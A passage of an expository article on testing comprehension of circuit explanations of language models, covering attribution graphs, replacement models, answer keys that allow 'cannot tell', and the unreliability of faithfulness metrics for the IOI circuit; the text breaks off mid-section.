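# Separating reader error from explanation incompleteness in comprehension tests of circuit explanations

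## Why can someone who understands an explanation still mispredict the model?

A circuit explanation describes which internal parts of a neural network produced some behaviour and how they did it. To test whether an explanation helps people, researchers can give it to readers and ask them to predict what the model will do. Wrong predictions are hard to interpret because the reader may have misunderstood the explanation, or may have understood it but needed information it left out.

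### An addition problem

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The paper's diagram shows several parallel paths to this answer. One path handles the last digit. Internal signals for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a signal for that pair of digits, which favours sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate that the sum is somewhere near 92, and combining this estimate with the last digit gives 95.

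To check the diagram, the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" signals. This also suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98 with high confidence. That answer seems to have a neat explanation. Nine plus nine is 18, so it is as if the model had lost the 6, added the 9 to itself, and kept the tens digit from the original problem.

Now imagine a reader who has followed all of this, and who has to say what happens when the researchers suppress "ends in 9" instead. By the same logic the model should add 6 to 6, get 12, and answer 92. It answers 91. (The reader is hypothetical. Ameisen and colleagues put no such question to anyone, and they warn that one should take this kind of numerology "with a grain of salt".)

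The wrong prediction of 92 seems to be partly the reader's error and partly the result of an incomplete diagram. The reader inferred from a single striking result that the surviving digit gets added to itself, but the diagram contains no such rule. It supports only the weaker prediction that knocking out either digit should leave the answer about the right size, and it doesn't settle the last digit. However, the diagram also leaves out whatever in Haiku produced a 1 in this experiment and an 8 in the other. A fuller account might have led the same reader to 91.

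### Three parties and two gaps

A reader can mispredict the model because of a gap or mistake in the explanation, or because of their own error. *Explanation incompleteness* is behaviour of the model that the explanation omits or gets wrong. *Reader error* is an answer that departs from what the explanation implies. An explanation often implies less about the model's behaviour than people assume.

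Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe the same chain as two links. An explanation has to reflect the model's reasoning accurately, and that accuracy has to turn into human understanding. They observe that many studies measure the first link, but the second is largely untested. They write about explainable AI in general, where a typical explanation is a heat map over the input, but the chain is the same for a circuit. Researchers usually call the quality of the first link *faithfulness*, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model does by some stated metric. The choice of metric matters because different metrics can give the same explanation different scores.

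A *circuit* is a part of a network's computation that, according to the researchers who describe it, produces a particular behaviour. *ADAG* (2026), which presents a system for interpreting circuits automatically, defines a circuit as the subgraph left after discarding every computation irrelevant to the output of interest. Ameisen and colleagues point out that usage varies a good deal. They draw *attribution graphs*, which show the steps that led a model to one output on one prompt. The nodes are mostly features, the interpretable units of internal activity called signals in the addition example, and the links show how strongly each node influences the next.

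The picture a reader sees is several steps removed from the model. The researchers first train a more readable "replacement model" to imitate parts of the original. They then trace the graph through a version of the replacement model that they have corrected to match the original on the prompt in question. They prune the graph because the raw version is far too large to look at, though even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes. Finally, they group related features into "supernodes" by hand, label them, and draw a simplified picture of the parts they find most noteworthy. Ameisen and colleagues can score how complete the graphs are, but they deliberately don't compute these scores for the simplified pictures, which leave out dull but necessary parts such as features for "this is a math problem". Each of these steps can widen the first gap before anyone reads the explanation.

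*Ablation* means replacing part of a model's internal activity with neutral or unrelated values to see what the rest does alone. In the addition experiment, the researchers went further and set each feature to the negative of its original value. They explain that setting features to zero often fails to change the output meaningfully. A test writer could easily get this detail wrong. If the writer tells readers that the experimenters "removed" the 9, the question describes an experiment that nobody ran, and the resulting errors come from the question rather than from the reader or the circuit.

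A *comprehension test* is a set of questions that measures whether a reader has understood an explanation. The best-known kind is *forward simulation*, in which the reader predicts the model's output on a given input. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) traces this design to a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim and notes that many explanations directly reveal the output, which makes the prediction trivial. An attribution graph has this problem because the output is one of its nodes. Useful questions about a circuit must therefore cover cases the reader has not seen, such as a different prompt or the same prompt after an intervention. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term *counterfactual simulation* for a test in which the reader sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts what the model does when the input changes.

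### Silent explanations and wrong ones

An explanation can imply nothing about the answer to a question about the model, or it can imply a false answer. The difference matters for testing because a careful reader can notice when the explanation implies no answer, but usually can't tell when the implied answer is false.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations leave things out. They give Haiku a passage that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt", and the model supplies "Sally". The graph shows a link from the earlier "Sally" to the output but little else. It does not show why the model attended to that word, because the method takes the model's attention patterns (which earlier words it draws on, and how heavily) as given. Suppose a tester asked what the model would say if the passage had also mentioned an Uncle Bob. Most people would still answer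 "Sally", and they would probably be right, but they would be relying on their own knowledge of English, because the graph does not show which name the model would choose.

The same thing happens on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph links the answer "B" to the letter B beside the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In the graph for a malware request with garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words are "error nodes", placeholders for activity that the method could not interpret, so readers can't trace where the model's refusal came from.

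A reader can understand an explanation completely and still mispredict the model if a feature is mislabeled. While working on addition, the researchers at first thought a feature for the specific pair "6 plus 9" was a feature for any sum ending in 5. They caught the mistake, but if they hadn't, a reader of the diagram could have been asked whether the feature is active on 37+58, which sums to 95. A reader who correctly applied the label would have said yes, but the feature is not active there because 7 plus 8 is a different pair.

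Even when the replacement model reaches the right output, it may do so by a different route from the real model. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, one version of the method shows features for Copenhagen and for Denmark reinforcing each other in a chain. The version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer collapses this chain, which makes the graph much simpler. To the extent that the real model contains the chain, the simpler graph misdescribes it.

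Some notation helps to keep these cases apart. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) treats the reader's understanding as a function from inputs to outputs, with an extra symbol, ⊥, for inputs on which the reader cannot infer what the model would do. The same symbol works for the explanation. For a test question *x*, write M(*x*) for what the model does, E(*x*) for what the explanation implies and R(*x*) for what the reader answers. Then:

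- The explanation is silent on *x* when E(*x*) = ⊥. The question is a *silent item*.
- The explanation is wrong on *x* when E(*x*) is a definite output and differs from M(*x*).
- The reader errs on *x* when R(*x*) differs from E(*x*), whatever the model does.

The *explanation key* lists every E(*x*) and includes "cannot tell" as a correct answer. The *model key* lists every M(*x*). In the addition example, on a strict reading, E is ⊥ for the last digit, M is 91 and R is 92.

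### Misreading and over-extending

Reader error also comes in two kinds. *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (Small, Xuan and colleagues, 2023) defines comprehension as the gap between the information in an explanation and the information the reader has understood. It describes failures of comprehension in the language of known and unknown unknowns. With an "unknown known", the explanation contains the information but the reader cannot interpret it. With an "unknown unknown", the information is missing from the explanation and the reader does not realise this.

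The plainer words are misreading and over-extending. A reader who looked at the addition graph and concluded that the "ends in 6" features control the size of the answer would be misreading it. The reader who says 92 is over-extending. Small and colleagues sketch a test that could catch both. A loan applicant learns that the bank refused the request because of an income of €42,000, then judges statements about the decision, such as that a higher monthly repayment would change it. The possible answers are true, false, "can't say" and "don't know". Offering the last two separately is a good idea because it distinguishes readers who recognise that the explanation leaves the question open from those who are lost.

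Over-extending is the more awkward kind of error because the explanation contributes to it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who were using explanations of a credit-scoring model. The participants generally did well when an explanation contained what they were looking for. When it did not, they often made up a plausible assumption about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that. For example, some looked at curves showing how one applicant's score changes as one input varies and concluded which input was most important, which the curves do not show. The study calls such explanations "leaky" because they hide complex details that people need to interpret them correctly. Nine interviews can establish that people make this error but give little evidence of how often.

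When marking a test, it seems best to count over-extension as reader error, because the explanation implied "cannot tell" and the reader gave a different answer. The explanation may still be worth fixing, but over-extension needs a different fix from a simple lack of information. In the interviews, further explanations from a dashboard or chatbot did not reliably correct a wrong interpretation that people had already formed. A follow-up study with 316 participants had more success with a chatbot that explicitly told people what the current explanation could not support, and why, before giving them a different explanation that answered their question.

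### One wrong answer, two possible causes

Xuan, Small and colleagues point out in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that when someone misunderstands a model after reading an explanation of it, it is unclear whether the person misinterpreted the explanation or the explanation misrepresented the model. They avoided this confound in their own experiment, with 200 participants, by explaining only logistic regressions and small decision trees. These models are simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so any misunderstanding had to arise between the explanation and the reader.

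Circuit researchers cannot show people the whole model instead, because models that need circuit explanations are too complicated to read directly. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own circuits as "only a partial description" of the computation. A test of such a circuit has to assume that a wrong prediction could come from the reader's error, from something the circuit leaves out, or from both.

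Suppose readers of a circuit diagram predict the model correctly on 60 of 100 questions. They may have followed the diagram perfectly, but its implications match the model on only 60 questions. Or the diagram may have been right on all 100, and they misread it on 40. Both cases produce the same score but call for nearly opposite responses. Mixtures are also possible, including cases where readers misread a wrong diagram and happen to reach the right answer.

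If the circuit was the problem and the team blames the diagram, they will redraw a diagram that was already clear, add colours and a tutorial, rerun the study, and get about 60 again. If the diagram was the problem and they blame the circuit, they may discard a sound analysis or spend months looking for a missing mechanism when the circuit was already complete.

Polishing the presentation of a poor circuit is probably the worse of the two mistakes, because more people will come away confident in something false. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) call a correct but ineffective explanation a wasted effort, and an effective but incorrect one dangerous. Polishing moves the poor circuit towards the dangerous category.

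Sokol and Vogt argue that studies which treat an explanation system as a single unit may not reveal which component succeeded or failed. They propose testing each component before testing the whole, as programmers do. Researchers would check the explanation's content against the model by computation and check its presentation with people. This is sound advice, but it is not quite enough for a comprehension test. A circuit can match the model well on average and still give no answer, or a wrong one, on the particular questions the tester chose, in which case a good faithfulness score does little to explain why readers got those questions wrong. To assign the blame for a wrong answer, the tester needs to know what the explanation implied on that question.

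## What does a circuit explanation itself predict?

The implications of a circuit explanation are harder to work out than those of most explanations, because researchers rework a circuit several times before anyone reads it. The first form is a model that a computer can run on any text, and the last may be a single English sentence. These forms don't all imply the same things, so the tester has to decide which one the explanation key describes.

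### One graph, from working model to sentence

Ameisen and colleagues introduce attribution graphs with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which they give to a small 18-layer research model. The model completes the acronym with "DAG".

Each layer of such a model has an attention step, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. The *replacement model* keeps the attention steps and swaps every MLP for a trained substitute built from features. The largest version for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active on an average token. A computer can run the replacement model on any prompt, so it always gives a definite prediction of what comes next.

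The replacement model's predictions are often wrong. The largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test included only fairly hard prompts, which the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher. The components that replace the MLPs lose a little of each MLP's output, and these losses compound because every layer works from the imperfect results of earlier layers.

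To get closer to the original model, the researchers build a *local replacement model* for one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale its activity. They also record the difference between each MLP's true output and the substitute's version, and add that difference back as a constant. These constants are the graph's error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs. A computer can also run the local model, but only to test the effects of changing its internal activity on this one prompt. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output, and the researchers suspect this is because it mostly affects the frozen attention patterns.

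The attribution graph describes the local model. The number on each link is the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and the numbers on the links into a feature add up to its total input. Anyone with all the numbers can therefore calculate what the graph predicts when a feature changes.

Two scores measure how much of the graph's influence runs through features rather than error nodes. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give definitions in words:

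- The *replacement score* is the fraction of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens through features.
- The *completeness score* is the fraction of links into the graph's nodes that come from somewhere other than an error node, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and the feature gets 60% of its input from the prompt and 40% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The completeness score is the average of 0.9 and 0.6, weighted by 1 and 0.9, which is 0.76. The completeness score is higher because it partly counts paths that start at an error node, which the replacement score excludes.

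One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, for a sentence that ends in "telephone", scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. When they instead trained a separate substitute for each layer, completeness on the same prompt was nearly the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. Both scores measure shares of influence on a single prompt, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that the graph predicts the model correctly 80% of the time.

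The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. Their default settings typically cut the nodes by a factor of 10 and the links by a factor of 500. On another acronym prompt, the default left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, with the discarded nodes counted as errors. Lighter pruning kept 236 nodes and scored 0.87, while heavier pruning kept 27 and scored 0.58. The researchers describe their thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable. A computer can still run a pruned graph, but someone has to decide what values the missing nodes take. The graph still produces "DAG" on its own prompt if those nodes keep their original values, but it may not if they are set to zero.

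Most readers see a hand-grouped diagram rather than the pruned graph. In an acronym example, the researchers put three features in one box because, although they respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, the acronym depends only on the word starting with D. Some boxes have odder contents, such as the Michael Jordan group in a diagram for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

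Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their diagrams, but Birardi and Paulo scored a hand-made one for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram sorts 21 features into five named groups. It scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement, so most of the influence on the answer does not run from the prompt to the output through the displayed features. Other diagrams may score higher or lower.

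The boxes and arrows in a circuit diagram carry no numbers, so a computer cannot run them as drawn. To run the features behind them, it needs a list of those features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) presents an open-source library that stores each diagram's groups of features in its web link, so that a program can extract them and intervene on them.

The final form is prose, which no computer can run as a circuit. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) studied how an older model, GPT-2 Small, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The analysis identified six attention heads, components that each carry out part of an attention step. A language model then turned the data into short texts. One text describes only one of the six heads, which gives 66.5%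 of its attention to Mary and 7.0% to John.

These texts scored 99% for quality, against 60% for fill-in-the-blank templates. But the quality score is a checklist of whether the text names specific heads, gives attention percentages, and mentions the prediction and both people. The templates lost 40% because their texts contained no percentages and did not mention John. A text could get full marks without giving readers a way to predict what happens when someone switches off the head it describes.

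### Why the graph's own prompt is no test

The local replacement model always gives the right answer on its own prompt, for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of its features. Write *y* for an MLP's true output on the prompt and *ŷ* for the substitute's version. The local model uses

*ŷ* + (*y* − *ŷ*) = *y*.

On the graph's own prompt, the local model's activity and outputs match the original model's exactly, because attention and rescaling are frozen and the error term supplies whatever the features miss. They would match even if the features were useless, so a tester would learn nothing about the explanation by asking about that prompt.

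Now suppose an experimenter suppresses a feature. The original MLP produces a new output, *y*′, and the substitute produces *ŷ*′, but the error term stays fixed at *y* − *ŷ*. The local model now uses *ŷ*′ + (*y* − *ŷ*), which equals *y*′ only if the substitute's error is the same after the change as before. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. An intervention is informative because the local model no longer matches the original automatically.

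New prompts are informative too, but to get an independent answer on them, the tester has to run the uncorrected replacement model, whose answer can differ from the original model's. A local model built for each new prompt would match the original, because its error terms come from running the original on that prompt. The explanation key would then be a copy of the model key.

It is also unclear how much a graph of one prompt implies about any other. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A box labelled "say 'during'" in one graph may therefore have no counterpart in the graph of another prompt, even when the model gives the same word.

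Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, and those can matter. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so the "can't answer" features are off for a question about Michael Jordan and don't appear in its graph. A reader who has studied only that graph has no basis for predicting the response to a question about the unknown "Michael Batkin", so the correct entry in the explanation key is "cannot tell".

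### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs' predictions by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how much the features downstream changed. The Spearman rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72, so features with more influence in the graph generally had larger effects in the model. This shows that the graphs are fairly good at identifying which features matter to each other, but not whether they correctly predict increases and decreases, because the comparison ignores direction.

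The experiment's design nearly guarantees some of this agreement. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C raises the chance of some word. With attention frozen, suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, because the experiment applies the same fixed weights that the researchers used to draw the link. Ameisen and colleagues say they get this effect "for free". The real test is whether C and the word's probability also fall. Similarly, in a comprehension test, questions about B mostly check whether people can follow an arrow, while questions about C and the output also depend on whether the circuit is right.

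The researchers also compared the whole local model with the original by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, so the sizes of the effects were already quite inaccurate. Both measures got worse over further layers, and the sizes lost accuracy much faster than the directions.

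These results look weaker than those in the paper's case studies, where interventions mostly did what the graphs suggested, but the test there was less demanding. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, checked whether other groups went up or down, and used the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. They acknowledge that this validation is very coarse and can't test the much finer predictions their graphs make.

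For an explanation key, it seems sensible to ask questions at the level where the evidence is strongest. With an acronym graph, it is fair to ask whether the signal for "say DAG" rises, falls or stays about the same. Asking what probability the model now gives to DAG would be a poor question, because the local model itself would probably get it wrong.

### What automatic labels lose

Readers get most of a diagram's meaning from its labels. Grouping and labelling a graph by hand can take an hour or two, so several teams have automated this. Their checks differ in how much they show about what someone can predict from a label.

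In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model describe each feature and sort the descriptions into groups. To validate a group, they gave the same model the group's description and asked it to pick out the one group member among ten feature descriptions. On 15 graphs that people had also labelled, the model picked correctly about 81 to 83% of the time for automatic groups roughly the size of the human ones, 67% of the time for the human groups, and 22% of the time for random groups.

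The method then did badly on addition, where researchers already knew about the separate paths for the last digit and the size. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 addition prompts, and only 12 of the resulting 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the other names described a surface feature of the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign. Yet in a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the same check. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores probably measure whether a group is coherent, and not whether it reveals meaningful structure. In an explanation key for one of these graphs, the answer to almost every interesting question would be "cannot tell", however well the labels scored.

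*ADAG* uses a check closer to prediction. A language model reads a group's label and estimates how strongly the group responds to each word of a text, or how much it raises or lowers each possible next word. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the true values. On eight groups from the Dallas example, automatic labels scored about the same as one expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and higher for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison somewhat favours the automatic labels, because the system wrote 20 candidates for each group and kept the one that scored best, and for outputs the same language model wrote the labels and made the estimates.

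A good score also does not guarantee that a reader will draw the right conclusion from a label. *ADAG* analyses a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to give dangerous advice about taking pills. By the paper's measure, the unmodified model did so in 28% of its answers. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label suggests. Most people would probably also expect more harmful answers after switching off a group labelled "medication safety deflection", but there were none in 50 attempts. A test writer who worked from that label would have put a definite prediction in the explanation key that was wrong about the model. The entry would still correctly record what the explanation implies, so the key has to be separate from the model's behaviour.

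Birardi and Paulo test labels by intervening on the features behind them. For each pair of US states, they suppress the features labelled as belonging to one state and amplify those belonging to the other, then check whether the model names the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features matched in number and layer. Results were weaker for other kinds of swaps, such as those between painters, of which only 18.9% succeeded.

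These figures are best cases, because the researchers tried seven combinations of features for each pair and, if the first strength failed, searched for one that worked. Success therefore means that at least one version of the swap had the effect a reader would expect from the labels. A reader asked about one particular version could reasonably predict a swap that didn't happen.

The same study suggests that completeness and replacement scores are a poor guide to whether labels work. For the Dallas graph, the automatic method grouped 458 features and scored 0.83 and 0.53, while the hand-made diagram used 21 features and scored only 0.70 and 0.30. But when the researchers redirected the other 49 states to Austin, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the hand-made ones 38. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a 2025 account of the same method, had relied mainly on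 the two scores for validation. The later version's emphasis on interventions is better for finding out what a diagram predicts.

### Running the circuit or reading the diagram

A tester can fill in the explanation key in two ways. One is to run the circuit on each question and record what it does. The other is to ask independent coders who have plenty of time and don't know the results to work out what the displayed diagram implies.

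Running the circuit is quick and repeatable, and it needs no judgement once the tester has settled the details. But the computer uses weights the reader never sees, so it can produce answers nobody could derive from the diagram.

In the acronym diagram, for example, a box called "say _A", for the middle letter of DAG, feeds a box called "say DA_". Suppose a coder is asked whether reversing the "say _A" signal would noticeably reduce the model's preference for DAG. The coder would see that the box represents a letter of the answer and might well say yes, or else "cannot tell". When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the signal, the effect was minor, partly because "say _A" contains a single feature, whereas a box like "say D_" contains six. The boxes look alike on the page. The effect became visible only when they made the intervention five times as strong, which someone with the model's weights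 could have anticipated.

The "synergy" feature could produce the opposite mismatch. If the question is whether anything in the Michael Jordan group responds to a memo about corporate synergy, the computed answer will be yes. A coder who sees only the label will answer no, as will any careful reader.

When the two keys disagree, researchers should score readers' answers against the coders' key, because it would be unfair to mark readers wrong for not using numbers they never had. The machine's key is still worth producing where possible, because its disagreements with the coders' key show how much information the researchers lost in turning the circuit into a diagram. If the circuit predicts the model's behavior well but the coders' key does not, a better diagram might help.

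The name `ReplacementModel` in the circuit-tracer library can confuse testers. The object bundles a model with its substitutes, but the library's intervention function changes feature values to check an interpretation against the original model, so its results belong in the model key. To find out what the circuit predicts, the tester has to calculate the effect from the graph's weights or run the local replacement model separately.

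### Writing the coders' key

Coders should work from exactly what readers will see, including the legend and any accompanying text. They should not have traced the circuit themselves, because they would know too much about what the boxes contain. Each coder answers every question alone and notes which boxes and arrows led to the answer. The tester should finalize the answer key before anyone compares it with the model's behaviour, since it is easy to find an implication in a diagram once you know what the model did.

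The hardest rule to write is the one that sets how much outside knowledge coders may use. Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Gemma-2-2B's answer to the Dallas question and added features for California, and the model's top answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The original diagram has boxes for Texas and capital cities but nothing about California, so coders could disagree about whether it implies this result. One might predict "Sacramento" because the mechanism clearly looks up the capital of whichever state is active. Another might object that the diagram shows this only for Texas.

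A workable rule is to let coders use common facts about the world but no unstated facts about the model. For example, they may use the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California, but may not assume that the model treats every state alike unless the diagram or its text includes that claim. Under this rule, the answer is "cannot tell", as it will be for many other questions. If the people who made the diagram want a definite answer, they can state the general claim, which a test can then check.

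Raw agreement between coders can be misleading because "cannot tell" will be so common. If two coders each chose "cannot tell" on 80% of questions and "falls" on the rest, at random, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The tester should therefore use a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, and calculate it before the coders discuss their differences.

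The coders will settle some disagreements through discussion, usually those where one coder missed an arrow. Others will remain because the diagram is ambiguous. If careful people with unlimited time cannot agree on what the diagram implies, the tester has no basis for calling a reader's answer an error, and should drop the question or clarify the diagram before the test begins.

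## How much of the model's behaviour do circuits miss, and do faithfulness scores show it?

Once testers have an explanation key, they can count how often it agrees with the model's behaviour. Researchers usually report a faithfulness score when they publish a circuit, but testers mostly can't use that score to skip the count, because some circuits with nearly perfect scores disagree with the model on most of the prompts where the model makes a mistake.

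### The indirect object circuit

In Mahale's example, Mary and John go to the store, and the model fills in "Mary" as the person John gives a drink to. Researchers call this task *indirect object identification* (IOI). Every prompt names two people and then repeats one name. The correct answer is the other name, because that person is the indirect object (the recipient).

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. "S-inhibition" heads (S is the repeated subject) use this to steer later heads' attention away from John, and "name mover" heads copy the other name to the output. Backup name movers do the copying when researchers ablate the main ones, and two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to.

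To score a circuit like this, researchers run the model on a prompt while ablating the heads outside the circuit, which means replacing their activity. *Zero ablation* sets it to zero. *Mean ablation* uses the average over similar prompts in which no name repeats, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". *Resample ablation* uses the activity from one such prompt. The last two preserve whatever the prompts have in common, such as their grammar, and remove information about which name appeared twice.

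### Scores that measure different things

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness with *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Call the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the other name the *margin*. The measure is then

logit difference recovered = (circuit's margin ÷ model's margin) × 100%.

A score of 100% means that the circuit's output favours the correct name exactly as strongly as the model's does. A higher score means that the circuit's output favours it more strongly, and a negative score means that the two outputs favour different names.

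Another common measure is the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to every possible next token *k*:

KL = Σ *p*<sub>model</sub>(*k*) × ln[*p*<sub>model</sub>(*k*) ÷ *p*<sub>circuit</sub>(*k*)].

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

*Per-item agreement*, a simpler measure, is the share of test questions on which the explanation implies the same answer the model gives. A reader who always answers as the explanation implies will get this score on the model key, so it is the test's *ceiling*. Readers can score higher only by departing from the explanation and getting lucky, or by knowing something it leaves out.

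The first two measures can't stand in for the ceiling because they are not shares of questions. If a circuit halves the model's margin on every prompt, it recovers only 50% of the logit difference, but it picks the same name every time, so agreement is 100%. Suppose instead that the model's margin is 3 on nine prompts and −1 on a tenth, where it picks the wrong name. A circuit with a margin of 3 on the first nine and +1 on the tenth recovers 108% of the average logit difference, but agreement is 90%.

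KL divergence has a similar problem. If the model gives Mary 90% and John 10%, and the circuit gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23, though both favour Mary. If the model gives Mary 51% and the circuit gives her 49%, the divergence is less than 0.001, but the circuit favours John. A reader who used the circuit to predict which name the model favours would be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

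Most published agreement figures come from running the circuit on a computer. They therefore describe an answer key generated this way, which never includes "cannot tell", rather than the key that coders write from a diagram. For a test with human readers, they only estimate the ceiling.

### How the ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable versions of the method and got very different scores.

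Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, which makes the circuit look better at the task than the model. This is worrying because this version of the test fits the original hypothesis best. The score also rose when they averaged over more prompts to get the replacement values, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. The score fell when they used resampled values instead of means or ablated at every token position.

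The faithfulness score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher scores. For example, suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 1.1. Averaging first gives 115%, while dividing first gives 90% and 1,100%, which average to 595%.

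Scores also varied widely between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) think this variation is mostly harmless. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, they tested circuits for IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 Small and another small model, and found that the extreme scores tended to come from prompts where the model's own response was close to zero. The score divides by that response, so an ordinary discrepancy can look very large. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model was generally smaller on those prompts than on others.

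This answers the worry about outliers well, but it doesn't help a tester much. When the model barely prefers one name, a small discrepancy is enough to change the circuit's choice, and the reader's answer is then wrong however small the gap in logits.

Measures based on answers also depend on the method used. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how often circuits for a copying task produced the correct next token under two tests. The strict test keeps only the connections in the circuit, while the looser one also keeps every other connection leaving the same components. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under the looser test. Readers see only the arrows in the diagram, so an answer key computed with the looser test could credit the explanation with answers that depend on connections they weren't shown.

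More fundamentally, Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes whatever makes the model produce a name, so a circuit must include that mechanism to pass. Mean ablation leaves the mechanism active, so the circuit only has to choose between names, as the published IOI circuit does. A tester can fairly ask readers which of the two names the model prefers, but the circuit is not enough to predict whether the model would say "Mary", "the" or "her".

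### The worst prompts

An average can also hide prompts on which a circuit fails badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such prompts by calculating the KL divergence for all one million pairings of 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts.

One of the worst cases was the prompt "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to". The model's top answer was "Erica". The circuit's top answer was "them" with several of the replacement prompts, but "Erica" with another. This makes it awkward to compute an explanation key by resample ablation, because the circuit's answer can depend on a replacement prompt that the reader never sees. A tester would have to fix the replacement prompts in advance, or record an answer only when most of them lead to it.

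This test was deliberately harsh because the replacement prompts could mention different places and objects, which the original researchers had kept the same. When places and objects matched, the average divergence for IOI fell from 5.15 to 0.59. The worst cases were still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In these cases, the circuit predicted with high confidence either the subject or a name from the replacement prompt.

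Many of the worst prompts in the harsher test involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects may activate parts of the model outside the circuit. This is only a plausible guess, because they had just eight objects. The published account of the circuit gives the object no role, so a careful reader would conclude that it makes no difference whether Justin gives a kiss or a basketball.

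The same study tested a circuit for prompts such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where the model should continue with a later year. Even in the ten cases with the highest KL divergence between the circuit and the model, both had the same top answer. A reader who had to name the most likely year would have got all ten right, so a case with high KL divergence is not necessarily a bad test question.

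### When the model is wrong

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured per-item agreement directly, separating prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. They generated 100,000 IOI prompts, and GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong one of the two names on 884 (0.9%). For example, given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model prefers Courtney, but the right answer is Sara. The researchers then ran several circuits on all 884 errors and on a sample of 10,000 prompts the model got right.

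They also calculated a normalised faithfulness score from the average margins:

*F* = (circuit − empty circuit) ÷ (model − empty circuit).

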